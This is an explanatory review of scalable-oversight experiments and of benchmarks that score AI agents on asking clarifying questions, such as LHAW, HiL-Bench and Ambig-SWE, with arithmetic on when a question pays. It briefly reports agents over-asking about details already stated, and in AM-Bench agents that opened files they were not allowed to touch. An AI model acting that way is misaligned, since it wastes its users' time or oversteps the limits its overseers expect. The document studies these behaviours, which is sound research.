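# Scoring oversight experiments in which the model may ask clarifying questions

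## Oversight experiments and what changes when the model can ask

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems that may be better than their supervisors at the task. Much of the training and checking of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, depends on people rating what a model produces. This works as long as the raters can tell good work from bad. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) proposed a way to study the problem before models reach the point where raters can't, in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, and later experiments still use their approach.

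The experiments use a design that Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021 under the name sandwiching. Researchers pick a task at which the model is better than an ordinary person but worse than an expert. Non-experts then have to get the task done reliably with the model's help, without consulting the experts or reading anything they have written. The experts judge the result only at the end. Cotra's example was whether people with no medical training could get a model to give only sound medical advice, without a doctor or a textbook to check it against. The non-experts are in the position everyone would be in with a system that outperforms all humans, except that here experts can still judge the result.

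Bowman and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, ran a simplified version with ten hired participants and a chat model of their own. Five people answered exam questions from MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in specialist subjects. The other five answered questions about short stories, with five minutes for a story that takes at least fifteen to read. All ten could ask the model anything. On the exam questions, participants alone got 57% right, the model at its best got 66%, and participants with the model got 75%. On the stories, the figures were 49%, 67% and 77%. The results need qualifying because an answer key stood in for the experts, the team dropped one participant from each group for doing too well unaided, and participants saw the right answer after each question, which a real supervisor of a superhuman system would not.

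Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) got a less encouraging result in *Confirmation bias*. They studied open consultancy, in which the model argues for whichever answer it prefers and the human decides whether to believe it. In their first study, 192 people each answered four two-option questions on law, medicine and the invented language Lojban, chosen so that the model, GPT-3.5, was right on three of the four. After questioning the model, participants were right 71% of the time, which was better than their first guesses (55%) but worse than the 75% they would have reached by always accepting its answer. In a second study, 106 people had about twenty minutes to research each question on the web. Half of them also got research guidelines written by GPT-4, the model whose answers they were checking, but they did no better (73% with guidelines, 74% without).

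The same team reanalyzed the 2022 data and found that participants who went beyond one turn of conversation were less likely to answer the exam questions correctly. The researchers suspect that participants answered the questions they already knew and deferred to the model on the rest. That strategy could raise the combined score above what either the human or the model would score alone, even if no one caught the model in an error, and it should help less as models improve.

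In the experiments above, the overseer asks and the model answers. Each test question also had one correct option, and nobody needed to find out what it meant. Bowman and colleagues listed their reliance on unambiguous questions among the limits of their experiment. In ordinary work, the person often has the missing knowledge, because they know what they want but have not written all of it down. A newer group of experiments therefore lets the model ask the overseer questions. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds the sandwiching experiment this way.

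### One question about a sales report

*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) introduces the problem with an example. A manager asks an AI agent, meaning a model that can open files and run programs, for a report of sales by quarter. She means the quarters of the company's financial year, which begins in, say, April, but she doesn't specify this. The agent spends thirty steps building a table by calendar quarter.

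The manager here is the *task giver*, who sets the task and could answer questions about it. She is also the *overseer*, who supervises the work. Her request is an *underspecified task* because it leaves out something the agent needs. The *intended reading* is financial quarters. A *judge*, which may be a person, another model or an automatic test, compares the finished table with that reading.

If the agent asks at its second step whether the user wants calendar or financial quarters, the most obvious change is that its table is now judged correct. Without the question, the table fails even if the sums are accurate, so the change in score doesn't reflect any improvement in the agent's spreadsheet skills.

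The question can also reduce or increase the manager's workload. Without it, she has to read the finished table, notice that the first quarter looks odd, work out why, write a correction and check a second table, or she notices nothing and takes the wrong figures into a meeting. With it, she types one word. But if she had wanted calendar quarters, the question would have interrupted her for nothing, and an agent that also asks about the currency and the file format may take up more of her attention than the table is worth.

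The answer to a clarifying question also settles what the request means, so the judge and model can no longer disagree about it. Suppose the model doesn't ask, and the judge fails its table of sales by calendar quarter. The model can fairly state in its covering note that the table shows sales by quarter, as requested, and checking the arithmetic won't resolve the disagreement. If the model asks and the user specifies financial quarters, a failed table can only be the result of bad work. An overseer needs to separate misreadings from bad work to know how far to trust the model, and a score from a run without questions combines them.

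### Simulated users

Experimenters often replace real managers with a *simulated user*, a second language model that plays the task giver. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) gives two reasons: real managers are expensive to recruit for every test, and different managers give different answers, which makes comparisons hard to repeat. In the experiments covered here, the simulated user has the intended reading of the task and answers the tested model's questions.

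The stand-in for the user can be very simple. Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Ambig-SWE*, started from 500 real reports of faults in open-source software. The tested model had to repair each fault, working from a vaguer summary of the report written by OpenAI's GPT-4o. GPT-4o also played the user, answering only from the original report and replying "I don't have that information" when the report didn't contain the answer. The team wanted a controlled way of getting the missing information into the run, rather than an imitation of real people.

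The method seems sound for that purpose, but it is less reliable for predicting what happens with human task givers. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 tasks and found the simulators excessively cooperative, so agents succeeded more often with them than with humans. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found that simulated users were politer than people and more likely to ask questions. Simulators are also hard to check. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* reports that three existing test suites all failed to detect a simulator that gave one agent kinder feedback than the others, although this changed the agents' scores and ranks. A user who answers every question promptly, correctly and cheerfully probably makes asking look easier and more useful than it would be in an office.

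### Four kinds of run

With a simulated user in place, an experimenter can set the same task in four ways.

| Kind of run | Instructions at the start | What reaches the model later | In the sales example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-specification run | Complete | Nothing | The request specifies financial quarters |
| No-question run | Underspecified | Nothing | The agent has to guess |
| Question-allowed run | Underspecified | Answers to whatever it asks | The agent may ask which quarters |
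| Forced-answer run | Underspecified | The missing piece, at a set moment | "Financial quarters, by the way" arrives at step ten |

The full-specification run measures how well the model performs when it has all the information it needs. Performance drops in the no-question run, where some of that information is missing, and asking clarifying questions can recover some or all of the loss.

Gulati and colleagues use all four. They give the forced answers at five set points, from 10% to 90% of the number of steps the same model needed with complete instructions. In those runs they disable the model's ability to ask, so that it can't get the information any other way. They let the model ask questions in a separate study of 300 sessions.

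Vijayvargiya and colleagues use the first three, under the names Full, Hidden and Interaction. Claude Sonnet 4, the strongest model in their comparison but long since superseded, solved 89% as many tasks in the Interaction runs as in the Full ones. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5 reached up to 80%, DeepSeek-v2 59% and Llama 3.1 70B 54%. The prompt in this experiment required the models to interact, because otherwise they mostly went ahead without asking, so the figures show how much answers help a model that has been made to ask. The simulated user also knew which files needed changing, which the original reports may not contain, so an Interaction run could supply help that a Full run lacked.

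The forced-answer run is useful because a poor score in a question-allowed run has several possible causes. The model may never have asked, may have asked about the wrong thing, or may have got a good answer and not used it. The last seems to have happened with Qwen 3 Coder. After the simulated user named the files to change, the model tended to search the code for them again, and it solved 52% of those tasks, compared with 55% of the tasks where it had not obtained the file names. A forced answer rules out the first two causes but not the third.

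### When a question pays

Whether the agent *should* ask about the quarters depends on how sure it is and on the penalty for asking. Suppose there are two readings, and the more likely one has probability p. A correct result scores 1 and a wrong one 0, and we assume the agent does the work properly once it has the right reading.

If the agent guesses, it picks the likelier reading and fails with probability 1 − p. If it asks, it acts on the answer. The answer misleads it with some probability e, perhaps because the task giver misread the question or replied carelessly. Asking also takes a fixed amount c off the score, the *price of a question*, whatever the answer turns out to be. So guessing loses 1 − p on average and asking loses e + c. The agent should ask when

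1 − p > e + c.

Take a 0.05 chance of a wrong answer and a price of 0.1, so that asking loses 0.15.

With p = 0.7, guessing loses 0.3 points per task on average, so the agent should ask. Over 100 such tasks, an agent that guesses gets 70 right and scores 70, while one that asks gets 95 right and scores 85 after a 10-point deduction for its questions.

With p = 0.9, guessing loses only 0.1 on average, so the agent should guess. Over a hundred tasks it scores 90, where asking would again score 85. But asking would get 95 tasks right instead of 90, halving the number of failures while lowering the score. Correctness alone and a score that penalizes questions can therefore rank the same two models in opposite orders. The break-even point is p = 0.85, and it depends on the penalty the experimenter chooses. With no penalty it would be 0.95, above which asking is useless because the answer is less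 reliable than the guess.

Hossain, Shayoni and Morol (2026) prove a rule of this form in *CAPTURE*, a paper on the memory of AI agents. Their proof assumes that two possibilities are equally likely before any evidence comes in, and that the answer is wrong equally often whichever is true. People's answers may well violate the second assumption. Suppose the agent thinks calendar quarters are 70% likely and asks "Calendar quarters, yes?", and half of the managers who want financial quarters say yes without reading properly. The chance of a wrong answer is then 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, and the gain from asking shrinks from 0.15 to 0.05. A question that presents both options evenly might avoid most of that loss.

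The rule also assumes that a misreading is never corrected. If the manager would spot the wrong table and have it redone, a misreading might lose the agent 0.3 of the score instead of all of it. At p = 0.7, guessing then loses 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 on average. Asking loses 0.05 × 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.115, since the manager would also catch a misreading that came from a wrong answer, so the agent does better to guess and redo the table if it guessed wrong.

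All this is a small case of what decision theorists call the value of information, which is how much a piece of information improves the decision that follows. The idea goes back to Raiffa and Schlaifer in 1961 and Howard in 1966. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) builds it into the training of AI assistants. The paper also cites Eric Horvitz's principles for systems in which person and program share the initiative, one of which was to use dialogue to settle key uncertainties while considering the burden of that dialogue.

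*Learning to Ask Good Questions* (Rao and Daumé III, 2018) uses neural networks to apply the expected value of perfect information to text. Its model ranks clarifying questions about a post by their possible answers, weighting each answer by its probability and by how much more complete it would make the post. The formula leaves out the effort of answering, so it can pick the best question but can't determine whether to ask at all. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) includes that effort by having a language model weigh the expected gain from a question against the mental effort it requires of the user, in settings from casual games to medical diagnosis.

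The fullest version comes from Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*. Their method, REVOIR, keeps several weighted guesses about what the user meant. For each question it might ask, it simulates the user's reply under every guess and estimates how good the final response would be. It asks only if that estimate, minus a penalty for asking, is higher than the estimate for acting immediately. On simulated household cooking tasks with hidden user preferences, Llama 3.1 70B with REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained specifically to ask questions, and it asked roughly a fifth as many questions.

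REVOIR also behaved as the arithmetic about corrections predicts. When the simulated user could correct a wrong answer afterwards, REVOIR asked fewer questions and its total of questions and corrections fell, whereas the total rose for every other method in that comparison, which was run on Llama 3.1 8B. Longer reasoning did not make up for the lack of such a rule in other models. GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions when its reasoning effort was above the low setting, apparently because it used the extra reasoning to improve its answer to the interpretation it had already assumed.

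## Deleting information from agent tasks and adding a way to ask

Whether to ask depends on how likely a guess is to be right, which nobody knows for a real request. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and Denton (2026) estimated this roughly by experiment. They took tasks that agents could mostly solve, removed part of the instructions and ran agents on what was left. Then they gave the agents a way to ask for the missing part. The team, at the AI data company Scale AI, published 285 underspecified tasks in February 2026.

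The 285 tasks come from three existing benchmarks. In MCP-Atlas (100 tasks), agents answer requests using outside tools such as databases and search services. In TheAgentCompany (85), they work on payroll, hiring documents and spreadsheets at a simulated software firm. In SWE-Bench Pro (100), they fix bugs in real software.

### What gets deleted

A language model first reads the complete task and marks the pieces that could go. It files each one under one of four headings:

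- **Goal** is what to produce, such as the file type or the columns of a table.
- **Constraint** covers rules like "top 5" or "last 12 months".
- **Input** is where the data are.
- **Context** is background, such as what a company means by a "qualified lead".

Each piece also gets two scores, each 0, 0.5 or 1. Criticality is how badly a wrong value would damage the result, and guessability is how easily an agent could recover the value alone. An output file's name has guessability 0 because nobody can work it out, while an input file's name has 0.5 because the agent can list the folder. The priority for removal is criticality × (1 − guessability).

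The model then rewrites the task, deleting one or more of these pieces, making them vague or replacing them with something generic. One spreadsheet task was to color the header cells sky blue, with the color code given, and center the values horizontally. With both details deleted, the agent has to change the background color and make sure that all values "are in their cells", which is odd enough that it might ask what this means. The generic version uses the phrase "an appropriate color", which is probably closer to what a hurried manager would write.

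It is hard to tell from the text whether a deletion matters, so Scale AI's *LHAW* ran agents three times on each shortened task and compared where the runs ended up. The notes to its code define the classes of deletion and give the right decision for each.

| Class | Three runs without questions | Right decision |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome-critical | No success, and the runs end in different states | Ask |
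| Divergent | One or two successes | Go ahead |
| Benign | Three successes | Go ahead |
| New task | No success, all runs end in the same state, and a judge model accepts the result | Variant discarded |

The decision for divergent tasks is questionable. An agent that succeeds in two runs out of three loses about a third of the score by guessing, roughly twice what asking lost in the sales report example. Some failures on these tasks will be mistakes that no answer could fix, which weakens the objection. But on MCP-Atlas, letting models ask raised success on divergent tasks by 4 to 13 points for four of the five models and made no difference for the fifth.

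### Discarding the new tasks

Deleting information can leave a request that is complete but different. Suppose the original asks for the five largest customers of the last twelve months, and the deletion removes the twelve-month limit. All three runs list the five largest customers of all time. This correctly answers the request the agent received, but the grading program still checks for the original answer and fails all three runs. If the variant were kept, it would count as outcome-critical, and the agent would lose points for not asking a question that nothing in the request prompted.

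Pu and colleagues gave the shortened request and the three final answers to a judge model, Gemini 3 Flash. They discarded a variant if all three answers agreed and completed the task as written, with no added assumptions. This removed 18 of the 233 candidates they had made by deleting information from TheAgentCompany tasks.

The filter makes the scores fairer, but it can also remove misreadings that matter to an overseer. In the sales report example, if three agents all use calendar quarters, the judge may accept the table as a full answer to "sales by quarter", and the filter then removes the variant. The manager still has the wrong table, and because the agents agree, she has no warning. If the judge treats calendar quarters as an assumption, the variant stays. The filter also does nothing when the runs disagree, even though two different tables may both be defensible and the grading program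 will accept only one.

Huang, Li and colleagues (October 2026) made the opposite choice in *AM-Bench* and kept scoring agents against rules they never saw. Each of its 48 tasks comes with complete instructions and in six other versions where the goal, context or constraint is missing or ambiguous. They ran five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.3, for a total of 20,160 runs. The constraints are mostly permissions, such as which files are off limits. When the constraint was missing, agents finished the work in 77.5% of runs, about as often as with complete instructions (77.0%), but all of those runs counted as failures because they broke the unstated rule. A manager might well be angry that an agent opened the salary files even if she forgot to forbid it, but when every model scores zero, the scores can't show which models are careful.

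### Who answers

The agents ask questions through a tool called *ask_user*, and GPT-4.1 answers as a simulated user. It sees the original task, the shortened one and a list of what the team removed. It is instructed to compare the two texts and briefly give the exact missing information, but only in reply to what the agent asked. For MCP-Atlas, the team made these instructions stricter. The simulated user may state only what the original task contains, and may not guess, use common sense or explain how to do the task. If the agent asks for several things at once, the simulated user gives the ones it has and says it can't remember the rest.

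Simulated users with looser constraints can mislead the agent. *PersonaCUABench* (October 2026) tested agents that operate a computer for simulated users of different kinds. It found that 78% of the users' answers added details absent from the task and 9% contradicted it. Agents scored 0.14 on cases with a contradictory answer and 0.29 on the others.

A strict simulator depends on the original text being complete, though. OpenAI has estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro tasks are broken, some because hidden tests enforce requirements that the prompt omits. On such a task, an agent could ask the right question and the simulated user would have no answer. This problem is probably less common in LHAW, since the models solved 87% to 96% of its 75 original SWE-Bench Pro tasks from the text alone.

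The agents' instructions also warned that an automatic grader would look for exact answers and that the task might lack critical information, which they should use the tool to get. They could still decide not to ask, but an agent without this hint would probably ask less. Even with the hint, ask rates (the share of runs with at least one question) are unstable. Gulati and colleagues used the same wording on a subset of LHAW's TheAgentCompany tasks. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of their sessions, compared with 87% in LHAW. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, compared with 79%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none, compared with 32%.

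Part of the difference may come from the harness, the program that feeds the model its context and runs its tools. Huang and colleagues ran each of their five models in four harnesses and found that the choice of harness affected the ask rate more than the choice of model did. Agents asked in 26.6% of underspecified runs under NullClaw and in 8.5% to 10.7% under the other three harnesses.

### What asking recovered

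LHAW has two scores. Pass@3 is the share of tasks the agent solves in at least one of three attempts. The checkpoint score is the average share of a task's intermediate goals it meets. All five models date from late 2025, and their makers have since replaced them.

| Benchmark and model | Ask rate | Pass@3, complete task | Pass@3, no questions | Pass@3, questions allowed | Checkpoint gain from asking |
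|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **MCP-Atlas** | | | | | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 100 | 47 | 78 | +23.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 100 | 46 | 72 | +21.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 100 | 42 | 74 | +22.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 87 | 39 | 71 | +23.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 93 | 44 | 65 | +17.1 |
| **TheAgentCompany** | | | | | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 48% | 61.5 | 31.8 | 38.9 | +8.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18% | 53.8 | 31.7 | 36.5 | +2.2 |
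| GPT-5.2 | 87% | 61.5 | 33.8 | 40.3 | +2.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79% | 53.8 | 29.4 | 35.3 | +6.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 32% | 69.2 | 31.8 | 36.0 | −2.8 |
| **SWE-Bench Pro** | | | | | |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12% | 93.3 | 69 | 73 | +7.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 81% | 88.0 | 69 | 91 | +8.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11% | 96.0 | 79 | 79 | +4.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 86.7 | 73 | 72 | +7.0 |

On MCP-Atlas, asking questions recovered more than half of the score that models lost to the deletions, but no model matched its score on the complete tasks. The gains were largest on the outcome-critical half of the variants, where models solved 8% to 14% without asking and 52% to 76% with asking. The gains also depended on the kind of information deleted. When a constraint was missing, models solved 31% to 37% of tasks without asking, and asking added 29 to 45 percentage points. When background context was missing, they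 solved 75% to 92% without asking, so questions could recover little.

Asking helped much less on TheAgentCompany. The models solved 15–20% of the outcome-critical tasks when they could ask, up from 2–15%, but they had solved roughly half of the complete versions. These tasks are longer, and knowing what the user wants is only part of the difficulty. On SWE-Bench Pro, only GPT-5.2 gained much in pass@3. Gemini 3 Flash never asked a question there, and its checkpoint score still rose by 7 points, so gains of that size can be noise.

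Newer models do not obviously ask better questions. In *PersonaCUABench*, on information tasks, where most of the omissions fell, GPT-6 Astra asked in 23.0% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%, and no other model passed 5%. Across all tasks, the models asked 609 questions. Only 24% concerned a requirement the user had left out, while 53% concerned something the user had already stated. Even when the agent asked about an omitted requirement, it often failed to meet it, eventually doing so in 10 of 33 such cases on information tasks and 14 of 20 on tasks that called for an action.

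Huang and colleagues didn't let a user answer the agents' questions. They estimated the value of asking by replacing the result of each run that asked with the average result of the same model and harness on the complete task. By this estimate, asking raises success from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal is missing and from 19.4% to 29.1% when context is missing, but only from 0% to 3.2% when a restriction is missing, because agents seldom ask about permissions. The estimates assume that a question restores everything the complete instructions would have given. LHAW's runs that allowed questions suggest this makes them too high, since even Opus 4.5, the best model on MCP-Atlas, scored 22 points lower than it did with complete instructions.

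### A supervisor, a standard user and a busy executive

The team also tested whether agents ask less when the user's time is worth more. They ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 on MCP-Atlas, 300 runs per version, and changed only a note about the user. In one version, the user was a supervisor waiting in a live session to answer questions, and the agent was told not to guess. In another, the user was a standard user, busy with other tasks but available. In the third, the user was an executive with high-stakes work, and the agent was told to interrupt only if it would otherwise get the facts wrong.

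The agent asked the supervisor 266 questions, the standard user 241 and the executive 124. With no note, it asked 186. Checkpoint scores also fell, from 64.9 with the supervisor to 63.1 with the standard user and 56.0 with the executive. The agent distinguished to some extent between more and less important gaps, asking the supervisor 0.99 questions per run on outcome-critical tasks and the executive 0.22 on benign ones.

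So a sentence in the prompt can more than halve the number of questions. It's less clear that the model dropped the right ones. The executive's agent asked 142 fewer questions in 300 runs but scored almost 9 points lower. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many points avoiding a question is worth, which the note didn't specify.

### What was wrong with the questions

A judge model checked for seven kinds of failure in the MCP-Atlas runs that contained questions. The most common was poor question quality, flagged in 97% of GPT-5.2's runs, 77% of Sonnet 4.5's and 45% of Gemini 3 Flash's. Most of these flags were for compound questions, in which the agent bundles several requests into one message.

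GPT-5.2 also had the highest rate of over-asking (38%), meaning that it repeated questions or asked about things the task already states. Gemini 3 Flash over-asked in only 8% of its runs but had the highest rate of under-asking (31%, against 21% for GPT-5.2). When the task ended in failure, the average rate of under-asking rose from 26% to 48%. Pu and colleagues read this as a sign that poor questions keep the models from recovering. Part of the increase may instead come from the tasks themselves, since a task with more missing information is easier both to under-ask about and to fail.

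Counting every compound question as a failure is strange. One message with three questions may be harder to answer fully, but it interrupts the manager once instead of three times.

### Gain per question

The team divides the gain in score by the number of questions to compare the benefit of asking with the burden. On MCP-Atlas, Sonnet 4.5 gains 0.13 checkpoint points per question and GPT-5.2 gains 0.05. They conclude that selective models gain more per question.

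The gain per question is in the wrong unit because it divides an average over tasks by the total number of questions in all runs. Scale AI defines the divisor as total questions, and the figures match that definition: Sonnet's 23.3-point gain divided by its 186 questions is 0.13. If the team had run each task six times instead of three, the average gain would have stayed at about 23 points, but the questions would have doubled to about 372 and the result would have dropped to 0.06, with no change in the model.

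Dividing the gain by the number of questions per run fixes this. Sonnet 4.5 asked 0.62 questions per run and gained 23.3 points, or 37.6 points per question. Giving the model the tool is therefore worthwhile as long as the penalty for each question is no more than 37.6 checkpoint points.

The question counts for the other models have to be partly reconstructed. Sonnet's published ask rate on MCP-Atlas (73%) and its average of 1.11 questions per run that asked imply 243 questions, but the team counted 186. The judge's review lists 167 Sonnet runs with questions, and 167 × 1.11 gives 185, close to the team's count. The same method reproduces all ten published gain-per-question figures for MCP-Atlas. The MCP-Atlas ask rates may count tasks on which *any* of three runs asked, although Scale AI defines the rate per run.

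With those counts, a price can be taken off the score. The last column below charges 5 points per question.

| Model, MCP-Atlas | Questions per run | Gain per question, corrected | Checkpoint score with questions | After a price of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.69 | 33.5 | 71.0 | 67.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.54 | 38.8 | 67.1 | 64.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.62 | 37.6 | 62.6 | 59.5 |
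| GPT-5.2 | 1.61 | 14.1 | 62.5 | 54.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.46 | 37.0 | 62.0 | 59.7 |

Without a penalty for asking, Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash score within 0.6 points of each other, in that order. With a 5-point penalty, Flash comes first and GPT-5.2 falls 5 points behind. The choice of 5 is arbitrary but hardly matters here, since Flash overtakes GPT-5.2 at any penalty above about 0.4 points. Flash's lead over Sonnet means little, since it is only 0.2 points and requires a penalty of about 3.8. The order of the three stays the same with the published ask rates instead of the reconstructed counts.

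First place is less secure because the team reports two checkpoint gains for Gemini 3 Pro on MCP-Atlas, 21.0 and 25.2. This report uses the lower one, which matches the published gain per question. With the higher one, Gemini 3 Pro would reach 68.6 after the deduction and pass Opus 4.5.

Even with the corrected unit, the ratio is a poor way to choose between behaviors. The executive's agent has the highest gain per question of the three personas, 40 points against 29 for the supervisor's, because it asks only the most useful questions. But the questions it drops would also have raised its score. With a penalty of 5 points per question, the supervisor's agent nets 60.5 points and the executive's 53.9. The executive's agent scores higher only if the penalty exceeds about 19 points per question, nearly a fifth of a whole task.

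The penalty also applies per message, so a model can reduce it by putting three questions into one message. GPT-5.2 already did this often, so its count of 1.61 questions per run probably understates how much the user had to answer.

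## Penalties for unnecessary questions in coding tasks

The 5-point penalty per question in the last section applied equally to useful and useless questions. In April 2026, Scale AI released HiL-Bench, a benchmark whose score falls only for useless questions and for gaps the agent never asks about. *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, by Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, takes 300 tasks that strong models could mostly solve and builds gaps into the instructions. Half are software repairs from SWE-Bench Pro. The other half come from BIRD, where the agent answers a question about a database by writing an SQL query.

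### Gaps that appear during the work

The team calls each gap a *blocker*. Human annotators put three to five blockers into each task, for a total of 1,131. Most are missing values (42%) or ambiguous requests (36%). For example, one query has to count "quick pit stops", but nothing defines "quick". The other 22% are contradictions, such as a request for figures on northern California schools that then names southern ones.

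The agent can question a simulated user, Llama 3.3 70B, at any point. The simulated user has a list of the task's blockers. If the question targets one of them, the simulated user returns the registered answer. Otherwise it returns "irrelevant question".

Asking everything at the start doesn't work, because many of the gaps are invisible until the agent begins. A request to filter by "overall" rating looks complete until the agent opens the database and finds seven similar rating columns. When Elfeki and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the SQL tasks and the question tool but no access to the database, it found 11% of the blockers, compared with 61% with access. General opening questions don't help either, since the simulated user rejects any question that doesn't isolate a specific gap. A message that covers three blockers gets an answer to one, so the bundled questions that GPT-5.2 favored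 in LHAW would help little here.

Annotators and independent auditors checked every blocker against seven criteria. A blocker must be realistic, fit the existing task, prevent a correct result, and have one exact answer. The agent must not be able to find that answer in the files or guess it, which rules out common defaults such as port 8080 or three retries. The answer to one blocker must not reveal the answer to another. The team then ran models on each task. The reference models could solve no more than 5% without the question tool, and at least one model had to get close to 90% with all the answers supplied.

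In the earlier rule, p was the chance that the agent's best guess is right. These checks make p close to zero for every blocker, so asking about one is always better than guessing. HiL-Bench therefore measures whether agents notice gaps, but it can't measure whether they weigh a fairly safe guess against the task giver's time, which is the harder judgment in the sales report example.

### The score

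Two ratios go into the score:

- **Precision** is the number of questions that target a blocker, divided by the number of questions asked.
- **Recall** is the number of blockers resolved, divided by the number of blockers in the task.

The score, Ask-F1, is their harmonic mean:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The harmonic mean of precision and recall stays close to the lower of the two, so an agent can't make up for very low precision with good recall.

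| Agent | Questions | Blockers resolved | Precision | Recall | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks about everything | 50 | 4 | 8% | 80% | 14.5% |
| Asks nothing | 0 | 0 | – | 0% | 0% |
| Asks one good question | 1 | 1 | 100% | 20% | 33.3% |
| Asks selectively | 5 | 4 | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The silent agent's precision is zero divided by zero, so strictly the formula gives it no value, and zero is the sensible reading.

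If every relevant question resolves a new blocker, the formula simplifies to 2k / (n + B), where k is the number of blockers resolved, n the number of questions and B the number of blockers. One more question then raises the expected score only if its chance of resolving a new blocker is more than half the current score. An agent at 80% needs a 40% chance, while an agent that has asked nothing has a score of zero, which a question can't lower. The penalty for an unnecessary question therefore rises with the agent's score, whereas it was fixed in the earlier examples.

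Precision counts any question that matches a blocker, including a second question about the same one, so an agent could raise its precision by repeating itself. The tested models don't seem to have done this. On SQL tasks, Opus 4.6 asked 4.5 questions per task, of which 54.3%, or about 2.4, were relevant. It resolved 61.2% of 3.99 blockers, also about 2.4, so it asked about one relevant question for each blocker it resolved.

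### What the models scored

The first four models that the team tested are from early 2026, and newer ones have overtaken all of them.

| Domain and model | Pass@3, complete task | Pass@3, questions allowed | Questions per task | Precision | Recall | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SQL** | | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0 | 5.3 | 1.0 | 55.3 | 14.0 | 22.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 17.3 | 1.7 | 54.3 | 22.7 | 32.1 |
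| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7 | 35.3 | 6.6 | 35.6 | 59.2 | 44.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7 | 39.3 | 4.5 | 54.3 | 61.2 | 57.5 |
| **Software** | | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 56.5 | 23.5 | 33.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 52.3 | 27.0 | 35.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 47.5 | 36.2 | 41.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1 | 9.4 | 4.7 | 26.3 | 34.6 | 29.9 |

The very large falls in pass@3 overstate how badly the models ask questions, because an agent generally has to resolve every blocker to solve a task. If Opus 4.6 had an independent 61% chance of resolving each of four blockers, it would resolve all four in 14% of attempts, and in at least one of three attempts 36% of the time, which is close to its actual 39% on SQL. The same calculation gives GPT-5.4 less than 1%, but it solved 17%. Either its good questions clustered on a few tasks, or it could do some tasks without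 all the answers.

Elfeki and colleagues describe the question score and the outcome as tightly coupled. That holds on SQL, where both measures rank the four models in the same order. On the software tasks, however, Opus 4.6 has the lowest Ask-F1 and the highest pass@3. It asked two to three times as many questions as the GPT models, and most were off target, but it solved about 14 of the 150 tasks, while GPT-5.3-Codex solved three. An overseer who cares mainly about finished work would choose Opus 4.6 despite its low Ask-F1.

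Models have since improved a lot. On December 5, 2026, Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* leaderboard listed Muse Wonder 1.0 at 79.7% pass@3 across both domains, Claude Fable 5.2 at 77.3% and GPT-6 Astra at 65.3%. The leaderboard isn't fully comparable with the paper, as it lists Opus 4.6 at 38.3% rather than the paper's 24%. But even compared with 38.3%, the best score has doubled in about eight months.

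### Telling complete issues from incomplete ones

Every HiL-Bench task has blockers, so an agent should always ask at least one question. *Ambig-SWE*, the 2025 experiment by Vijayvargiya and colleagues, includes both incomplete and complete issues.

Interaction raised the number of solved issues by up to 74% compared with runs where details were hidden, but every model still solved significantly fewer than it did with the full text. It is uncertain how much of its full-text score Claude Sonnet 4 recovered, because one version of the paper reports 61%, well below the 89% given earlier. Some models had less to gain because they did comparatively well with the details hidden. Sonnet 4 made up for missing information by exploring the code at length and trying several fixes.

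In a separate test, the team randomly gave each model either the complete or the shortened issue and recorded whether it asked a question in its first three turns. The prompt was neutral (ask if something is unclear), moderately encouraged questions, or strongly encouraged them (success depends on having all the details). The errors under the neutral and strong prompts were as follows.

| Model | Neutral: asked about a complete issue | Neutral: silent on an incomplete one | Strong: asked about a complete issue | Strong: silent on an incomplete one |
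|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8% | 44% | 3% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0% | 81% | 36% | 10% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 0% | 97% | 6% | 66% |
| DeepSeek-v2 | 30% | 31% | 4% | 94% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 46% | 57% | 93% | 6% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

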